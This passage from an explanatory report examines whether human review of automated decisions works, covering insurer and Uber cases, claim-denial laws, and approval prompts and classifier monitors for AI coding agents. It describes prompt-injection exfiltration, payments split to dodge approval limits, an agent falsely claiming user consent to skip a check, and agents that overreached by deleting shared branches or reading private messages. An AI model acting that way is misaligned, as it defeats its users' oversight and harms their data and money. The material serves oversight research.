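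In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the families pursue their breach-of-contract claims (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). He dismissed several other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining case depends on a promise in the plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that this promise was also why the court let the families demand so many records.

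On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the families internal records, including any about whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The order doesn't establish what those records contain.

UnitedHealth has since added another defence, based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has accepted. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the change on 1 September and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth's staff exercised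 their own judgment.

### Uber's two reviewers in Krakow

Uber had to prove that its reviewers made real decisions, and it failed. Four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, took Uber to court after it closed their accounts for suspected fraud. They relied on the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions.

Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, following internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed a driver's account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process, and that Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. Uber therefore won the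 first round without having to show what the team had done in any driver's case.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that result on 4 April 2023. The review team worked in Krakow and had no personal contact with the drivers. The judges had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to blocked drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts for good, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to TaxiPoint. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", in a translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the chambers of the drivers' barrister.

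The court decided only that Uber hadn't proved its Krakow team worked carefully, so the team may have done so. But requiring two reviewers to agree adds less than it seems to if both see the same fraud signal and neither asks the driver for an explanation. A driver who took a long detour might have been avoiding a closed road, and asking him is the obvious way to find out.

Two linked judgments the same day, one against Uber and one against its rival Ola, concerned drivers' access to their data. Ola's drivers wanted information about their fraud scores, earnings profiles and ride allocation. The court had to decide whether these significantly affected drivers, which left less room for an argument about a review team. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the outputs that counted as automated decisions across the cases included fraud scores, ratings, prices and ride allocation.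 Eight months later, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score similarly in the SCHUFA case.

The drivers won information about how the companies had made these decisions, but not the return of their accounts. Uber was slow to provide that information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in two drivers' cases, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

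The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL. The fine covers events from 2018 to 2022, including temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority also said that software had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber replied that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals, Euronext reports. Much of the case concerns decisions that allegedly had no reviewer, so the fine adds little to what is known about the Krakow team. In 2026 Uber also faced a Dutch collective claim alleging that it sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

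### Who gains from a quick review?

In all three companies, a careful review would have cost the company time or money, while somebody outside it paid first for a mistake.

| | Cigna | UnitedHealth | Uber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What would careful review add? | A doctor opening the file | A clinician judging the patient's progress, whatever the estimate | A conversation with the driver |
| What did managers measure? | Cases cleared per month, according to company documents | Closeness to the tool's estimate, allegedly | Not public |
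| Who pays first for a wrong decision? | The patient, often a few hundred dollars | The patient or family, who pay for care or go without | The driver, who loses income |

A doctor whom Cigna judged on volume could still refuse to sign a denial, though each refusal would slow her down. At UnitedHealth, if the allegation is true, disagreeing with the tool counted directly against an employee.

Of the three companies, only Cigna has enough public figures for a rough calculation. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. Its staff estimated that listing the test would block more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to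 process.

Suppose an ordinary denial costs $200 in staff time. Denying 1,000 of these claims saves $135,000 in payments but costs $200,000, so the insurer loses $65,000 even if every denial is correct. With batch signatures, the staff time costs almost nothing. Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If all 50 of them win, and each appeal costs another $200 to handle, the insurer still keeps about $118,000.

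Cigna therefore had little financial reason to review these claims properly. It could profitably deny them unread or keep paying them unread, and it added the test to the list. The calculation excludes lost customers and legal costs. It also counts the whole saving as Cigna's, although employers pay the claims and get much of the benefit in plans that Cigna only administers.

Appeals may be even rarer than Cigna assumed. According to a PBS report by Rogin, federal data show more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, two of the 1,000 patients would appeal. Patients may also not realise how their claims were handled. One of those suing Cigna received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but says he learned how Cigna had handled his claims only from the 2023 article.

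### California's SB 1120 and the laws that followed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation after ProPublica's article, according to HealthLeaders, but the states moved faster on legislation. California's SB 1120, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's circumstances and medical history. A tool that helps with reviews must also consider the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect how insurers use these tools.

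The act's wording seems to cover both PxDx and tools like nH Predict. PxDx is software even if Cigna is right that it isn't an algorithm, and nH Predict estimates a patient's needs from other patients' records. But the act doesn't say how long a doctor must spend on a case or which files she must open, so an insurer could still try to comply by having a doctor sign off quickly.

The rule that only a health professional may deny care wasn't new either. It was already California law in 2022, when Cigna's doctors were averaging 1.2 seconds per case, and the patients used it against the company. SB 1120 adds explicit limits on the software, but an insurer that ignored the old rule or read it loosely may do the same with the new one.

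When a statute requires medical review, an insurer sued for breaking its promise of review can't avoid the duty by removing the promise from next year's plan. Drozd observed that Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that gives the decision to someone or something other than a health professional. He also thought that requiring professional review would probably lead insurers to pay more claims. A possible reason, given the nerve-test figures, is that properly reviewing a small claim can cost more than paying it.

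State insurance laws like SB 1120 generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Federal law also largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage, so the families suing UnitedHealth could not have relied on a similar state law. The federal Medicare agency said in February 2024 that Medicare Advantage insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. It did not address targets that reward staff for matching the prediction.

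Other states have adopted their own versions. Texas has barred automated systems from making these denials, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally since July 2026, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule more directly addresses the problem at Cigna, where a doctor reportedly adopted the software's answer.

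Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these laws changed what reviewers do. A useful study would compare how long doctors kept files open and how often they rejected a proposed denial before and after a law took effect. Insurers hold those records and have little reason to release them. The 1.2-second figure for Cigna came from internal scorecards, and the families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get its records.

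## Does approving an agent's actions one by one keep it under control?

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands is usually risking her own files, so she has more reason to read each one than Cigna's doctors, who signed denials that patients paid for. She also sees each command before it runs. Even so, when Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested 1,053 people, they approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

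### How permission prompts work

An agent works in a loop. The AI model proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and the program around the model checks it against permission rules. The program runs the action, refuses it, or pauses and shows the user a permission prompt. The user can usually approve once, refuse, or approve and turn off prompts for actions of that kind. The model receives the result and proposes its next action.

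Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Other products ask less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that Cursor's built-in tools could change files inside and outside a project without asking the user. Office agents also pause for approval. Users of Amazon's Bedrock Agents can confirm an action, or take over and correct its details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

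An agent that does more sends more approval requests, and one session can involve hundreds of actions. Suppose an agent takes five seconds to prepare each request and the developer takes ten to read it. The agent then spends two-thirds of the session waiting. If a new model works twice as fast, the agent waits for four-fifths of the session. The developer can read less, or she can use the waiting time to run three agents at once, which triples the number of requests.

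Careful reading doesn't always help either, because most prompts show a command but not its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a dense line of code that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched the result. The user could also choose not to be asked about that editing command again. A short request can be even harder to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file.

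### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate had reached 97% by August and treats this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

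That may be true, but a high approval rate proves little here, as with Spain's VioGén scores. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those and approve 99%. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have improved or the more cautious users may have switched to another mode.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of plans, and suggests that people look harder at plans. They may, but a plan also contains many steps to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, she would reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time without paying any more attention. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach.

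Users' settings are better evidence that they are impatient with approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. They may still be supervising the agent. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), usage data show that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to have replaced approval with live monitoring.

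### Anthropic's test with planted commands

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

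Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so adding human review to auto mode in this test would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers working on their own computers might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

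The comparison also favours the classifier, the model that checks actions in auto mode. Anthropic both wrote the classifier's rules and chose what counted as clearly dangerous. Its account of this test doesn't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, although an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it says that business teams using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes.

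Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model rate the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it was if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

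### What independent researchers found

Two smaller studies, neither by a company that sells agents, found that people caught more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

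The other study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), tested what an approval prompt should show. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

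Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when the prompt also showed the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. Another version connected the relevant steps in a statement of what the action would do, for instance that an attachment came from raw invoice rows, and with it they approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the further gain from connecting the steps could be due to chance.

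| Test | Who reviewed | How common were harmful requests? | Share stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers on office tasks | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software, on everyday tasks | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

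People did worst where harmful requests were rarest, as they do when searching images for rare targets. Real agents probably resemble Anthropic's test more in this respect, since few developers see six dangerous requests out of 12. But rarity can't explain the whole difference, because Yan's participants also read plain descriptions such as "read recent bank transactions", which are easier to understand than shell commands. Some of the approvals in that study may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68% of the harmful requests.

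Better prompts take longer to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest one, which volunteers found considerably more demanding. At those speeds, 200 requests would take 54 minutes with the conventional prompt and about an hour and 50 minutes with the fullest. Volunteers with the fullest prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they knew their task was to judge requests. Reviewers would find it hard to sustain that level of attention for 200 requests a day.

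### The comparison with login prompts

NIST compares approval fatigue to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker with a stolen password triggers repeated login notifications on the owner's phone until she approves one. NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often also train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving.

An agent's requests may be even easier to exploit than login notifications. Someone who gets a login notification at 3 a.m. without having tried to log in should be suspicious, but a developer who has started an agent expects its requests, so a dangerous one doesn't stand out. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

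Reflexive approval also makes the record less useful. Organisations keep approvals partly to prove later who authorised an action. If a developer clicks "allow" without reading, the log correctly identifies her but doesn't show whether she understood the request, even if her approval is tied to one exact action. NIST warns that this undermines the accountability that human approval is meant to provide.

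### Approving a plan

A person can approve the agent's plan once instead of each step separately. She makes fewer decisions and can see the purpose of the whole task. She may also get better information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that products tend to present plans and file edits in useful detail but show only a single line of code for most command approvals.

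A plan can still leave out the detail that matters. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent searched the shared server for matching branches and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. He would probably have approved a plan with the step "delete old branches". He needed to see which branches would be deleted, and the agent may not know that until it starts work.

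The agent may also read something during the task, such as a prompt injection in a web page, that changes its behaviour. An approved plan protects the user only if software outside the model stops the agent from departing from it. Intermediate checkpoints can help. In an experiment described in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred this approach. However, the time saved doesn't show that the work was safer.

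### Approving only costly or irreversible actions

Another approach is to let the agent read files and run tests freely but require approval before it deletes records, spends money or publishes anything. The person can then concentrate on the requests where a mistake would do the most damage. This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation which assumes that each prompt makes the person more likely to approve the next one. In that simulation, reducing the number of prompts helped only if the important ones remained.

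Simple limits are easy to get around. In the same simulation, an attacker split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval and succeeded every time. When the system also limited total payments over a period, the attack never worked. An organisation that requires approval above $1,000, as Okta suggests, would need a similar limit on total payments to stop an agent from making ten payments of $900. The auditor scenario is harder to deal with because the amount isn't the problem and each step seems allowed.

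People can also set the rules badly. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action individually. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, although the study can't show this. Users in all three groups felt similarly in control.

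### Sandboxes and rollback

A sandbox restricts which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, which limits the damage from a mistake inside it. The restrictions also interfere with ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked software tests and builds. Many coding agents then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, some users turn the sandbox off.

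Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't explained enough (some reports fell into both groups). These numbers don't give a failure rate, because people are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful use. But mistakes can be serious, since 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss.

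They also built an alternative called YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes in a separate area. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. At the end, the user reviews the changes together and decides whether to keep them. The system interrupts her earlier only for sensitive access, such as an attempt to read her login keys. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them.

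A computer can undo changes to a file by keeping the old version, but it can't unsend an email or make an outsider forget a stolen password. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer actions people can reverse, such as writing a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin. The benefits agency could hold each day's suspensions overnight instead of stopping payments immediately. Caseworker-218 would see the whole batch the next morning and might notice that eight of the claimants had the same wrongly dated letter.

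### Letting one AI system screen another

Anthropic's auto mode is one example of automated screening. In its original design, the agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, because the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, deliberately erring towards blocking, and then reasons only about the actions it flagged.

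When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which then tries a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A separate check scans the material the agent reads for prompt injections. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

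The best argument for screening actions with a classifier is that boredom doesn't affect it. In Anthropic's test, the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Designers can also choose its inputs. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a confident explanation can't sway its decision as it might sway an employee's.

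The classifier still makes mistakes. In Anthropic's own first evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's history.

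Anthropic later commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injection attacks against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, when Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so this test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

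Critics of automated screening also object that an agent and its checker may misunderstand the same request in the same way if they come from the same company and were trained on similar data. A blind spot would then affect every user at once, whereas a thousand developers reviewing actions themselves would make different mistakes. Anthropic's tests don't measure how often the two models fail together on ordinary work, and there is still little independent evidence. Yan cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after an ambiguous request.

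A screener that only flags actions still depends on a person to block them. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed every action and sent all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. They blocked slightly less overreach than people who were asked about every action, though they saw ten prompts instead of 18. Auto mode normally blocks a dangerous action instead of asking about it. This avoids the problem, but nobody considers whether the block was right unless the agent or the user raises it.

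The benefits agency would face a harder choice about what its classifier should read. A classifier designed like Anthropic's would receive caseworker-218's request to process her queue and the agent's proposed suspension of payment on case 4471. It would not receive the hospital letter, because Anthropic leaves out the documents an agent has opened to keep hidden instructions away from the classifier. If the agency let its classifier read the file, the classifier might find the letter, but a claimant's hidden instructions could also reach it.

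For most coding work, auto mode is probably safer than the quick click-through approvals it replaces. The tests compared it with what people actually did, so they don't show that it is safer than careful review. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

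### Who decides when to ask a person?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This is good advice because an agent that misunderstands a task may also misjudge how risky its next step is, and an attacker who controls the agent could tell it not to ask. In the simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack succeeded because the system skipped approval when the agent falsely claimed that the user had requested a change to its stored memory.

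The agencies also recommend automated screening, in which a second agent checks new tasks against policy. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and for high stakes they want a person's approval as well. They give system resets and deleting critical records as examples of actions that need human review, and they would hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

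Whether auto mode follows this advice depends on how an organisation sets it up. People choose the criteria, since Anthropic wrote the classifier's general rules and customers can add their own, but a model decides whether each command falls under them. Claude Code applies fixed permission rules before the classifier runs, so an organisation can use those rules for its most serious actions instead of relying on the model's judgment. For example, it could require a person's approval for every change to a live system and leave routine commands to auto mode.

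The agencies' examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include "network egress", which means sending data out of the organisation's network. Following this literally would be difficult because a coding agent contacts outside servers whenever it downloads a software component, and asking for approval each time would bring back the flood of prompts. A list of approved destinations would avoid most of them.

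Sorting actions by their impact works well for coding because most commands don't delete or publish anything. It helps the benefits agency less because every suspension has a high impact, so Caseworker-218 would still have to decide 80 of them in an afternoon.

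## What makes human review effective?

More time removes only one of several obstacles to effective review. If the benefits agency gave caseworker-218 eight suspensions in an afternoon instead of 80, she would have half an hour for each. She might still miss the hospital letter if the agent's summary led her to think nothing else in the file mattered. Or she might find the letter and sign anyway, because her manager counts refusals against her.

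### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
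- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or whose work is too dull to hold a normal person's attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

The first condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody reads. An unpleasant option still counts as a real one. A caseworker who must write a page to justify each refusal has the power to refuse, but the extra work may weaken her intention to use it. The fourth condition can also fail when one person has two conflicting jobs. A caseworker whose manager judges her on money saved has a reason to approve the suspensions she is supposed to question.

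Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also roughly what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible. On this account, a reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a harm doesn't deserve blame for it. People in that position seem to agree. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants in a simulated drone crash felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash when they had no meaningful choice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should consider their design instead of scapegoating her.

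The four conditions can help an agency work out why a review failed. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. An agency could easily declare all four conditions satisfied, so it also has to measure what its reviewers catch.

### Three aims and three layers

In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three aims, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, for instance when the benefits agent can't read a document. Error detection means noticing a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means that people and the system together do better than either could alone.

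An agency should know whether it is promising synergy or handover. In the pooled experiments, people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so synergy is a poor default assumption. Handover is a more modest aim, but it doesn't help a claimant when the agent is confidently wrong, because nothing prompts a person to take over.

The framework also divides oversight among several people. In the real-time layer, a caseworker checks individual suspensions and can stop them. In the systemic layer, an analyst looks at the results of many cases and can change the agent or the way people use it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the law and the agency's contracts, and can order changes.

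If caseworker-218 finds the hospital letter under the wrong heading, she can save one claimant's payment. If she also reports the error, the analyst may discover that one scanning office has been misfiling hospital letters for months, and have the agency correct the files before the agent reads them. But the report has to reach someone who can act on it, and the analyst may never see the pattern if caseworkers record only "approved" or "refused".

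Gaube and colleagues applied a planning template based on their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise exposed unclear responsibilities, but they didn't test whether oversight organised this way catches more errors.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking a reviewer for her judgment before showing her the machine's is one way to protect it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

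Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or choosing to click a button. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before they accept an answer.

| What participants saw | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
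| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong AI suggestions that people corrected, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second wait.

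The overall score hardly moved, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good suggestions. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. The gain and the loss cancelled out in this experiment. If the benefits agent were wrong once in 20 cases instead of once in four, the same effects would catch about ten more errors per 1,000 recommendations but turn about 48 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. The five-point drop is an inference and may be due to chance, but an agency that introduced forcing would need to watch for it.

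Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only those who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly when the AI was wrong. The subjects were laypeople choosing food for about 15 minutes, so this laboratory evidence is a poor guide to how caseworkers would perform after months of use. The main drawback for the agency is easier to predict, because a caseworker who decides first has to read the file without the agent's help, and the agency loses much of the time it hoped to save.

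### Explanations and independent evidence

Explanations take much less of a reviewer's time, but the results are worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations don't help people use a prediction well. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, even when they have no connection to how the algorithm reached it.

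How well people review automated decisions depends partly on the kind of explanation they are given. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), showing how much each factor contributed to a prediction gives the reader nothing to check. In experiments, people made better decisions when they saw comparable examples, and they judged a language model's answers better when they could open a source or notice an inconsistency.

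The benefits agency could therefore link each sentence of the agent's summary to a page in the file. The links would expose a misread income but not an omission. For example, "The claimant has not answered two letters" is true, and its links would lead to both letters. A list of the documents the agent didn't use would be more helpful here because it would include the scanned hospital letter.

The remedy with the best support from a real workplace is giving reviewers information that doesn't come through the machine, which the Allegheny County hotline workers had. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reviewers who form a judgment separately from the system and those who base theirs partly on the system's description of the case. A caseworker who reads only the agent's summary is in the second group and will find it hard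 to notice what the summary leaves out.

The reviewer could get separate information by telephoning the claimant. Five-minute calls in 1,000 cases would take 83 hours, or a full day's work for about 12 reviewers. The woman in hospital might not answer, so the agency would also have to treat an unanswered call as a reason to investigate further, not as confirmation that she no longer qualifies.

### A second reviewer

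Breast-screening programmes in many European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, so the idea of a second reader is well established outside AI. Its effect depends on how the organisation combines the two opinions. Take the earlier example in which the agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors and overturns 4% of the correct recommendations. If two such reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results are:

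| Rule for stopping a suspension | Wrong suspensions that go ahead | Correct suspensions that reviewers stop | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Either of two can stop it | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The rule that makes the fewest errors overall wrongly leaves four times as many people without money as the rule that makes the most errors. An agency that chose a rule by its total accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one for its claimants.

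In practice, two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because both usually see the same file. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk of diffused responsibility when they applied their template to a hiring system with two official overseers. The agency can reduce the risk by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second, or by having one read the file while the other calls the claimant. Either way, it must double its staff or halve the time per case.

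### Planted errors and reopened approvals

Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. Anthropic did the same with dangerous commands, and the benefits agency could do it by adding invented cases with known errors to the queue.

A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If the agency plants one a day and its reviewers catch 12 of the 20 in a month, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted cases also have to resemble real failures. Reviewers who catch every suspension with an impossible date of birth may still miss every misfiled letter. Reviewers will approve some planted suspensions, so the payment system must block them.

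Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's mistakes during training became better at spotting them later. Green is less hopeful, citing evidence that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

To estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, the agency has to reopen a random sample of approved suspensions. Planted errors can't provide this estimate, because the agency chose how many to plant. Someone who hasn't seen the first decision should investigate each sampled case, if possible by contacting the claimant. An investigator who reopens ten cases a day will have 200 after 20 working days. If ten of those approvals were wrong, the true share among all approvals is probably between 2% and 9%. Sampling protects few claimants directly, but it can reveal many mistakes in a queue with a healthy-looking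 override rate.

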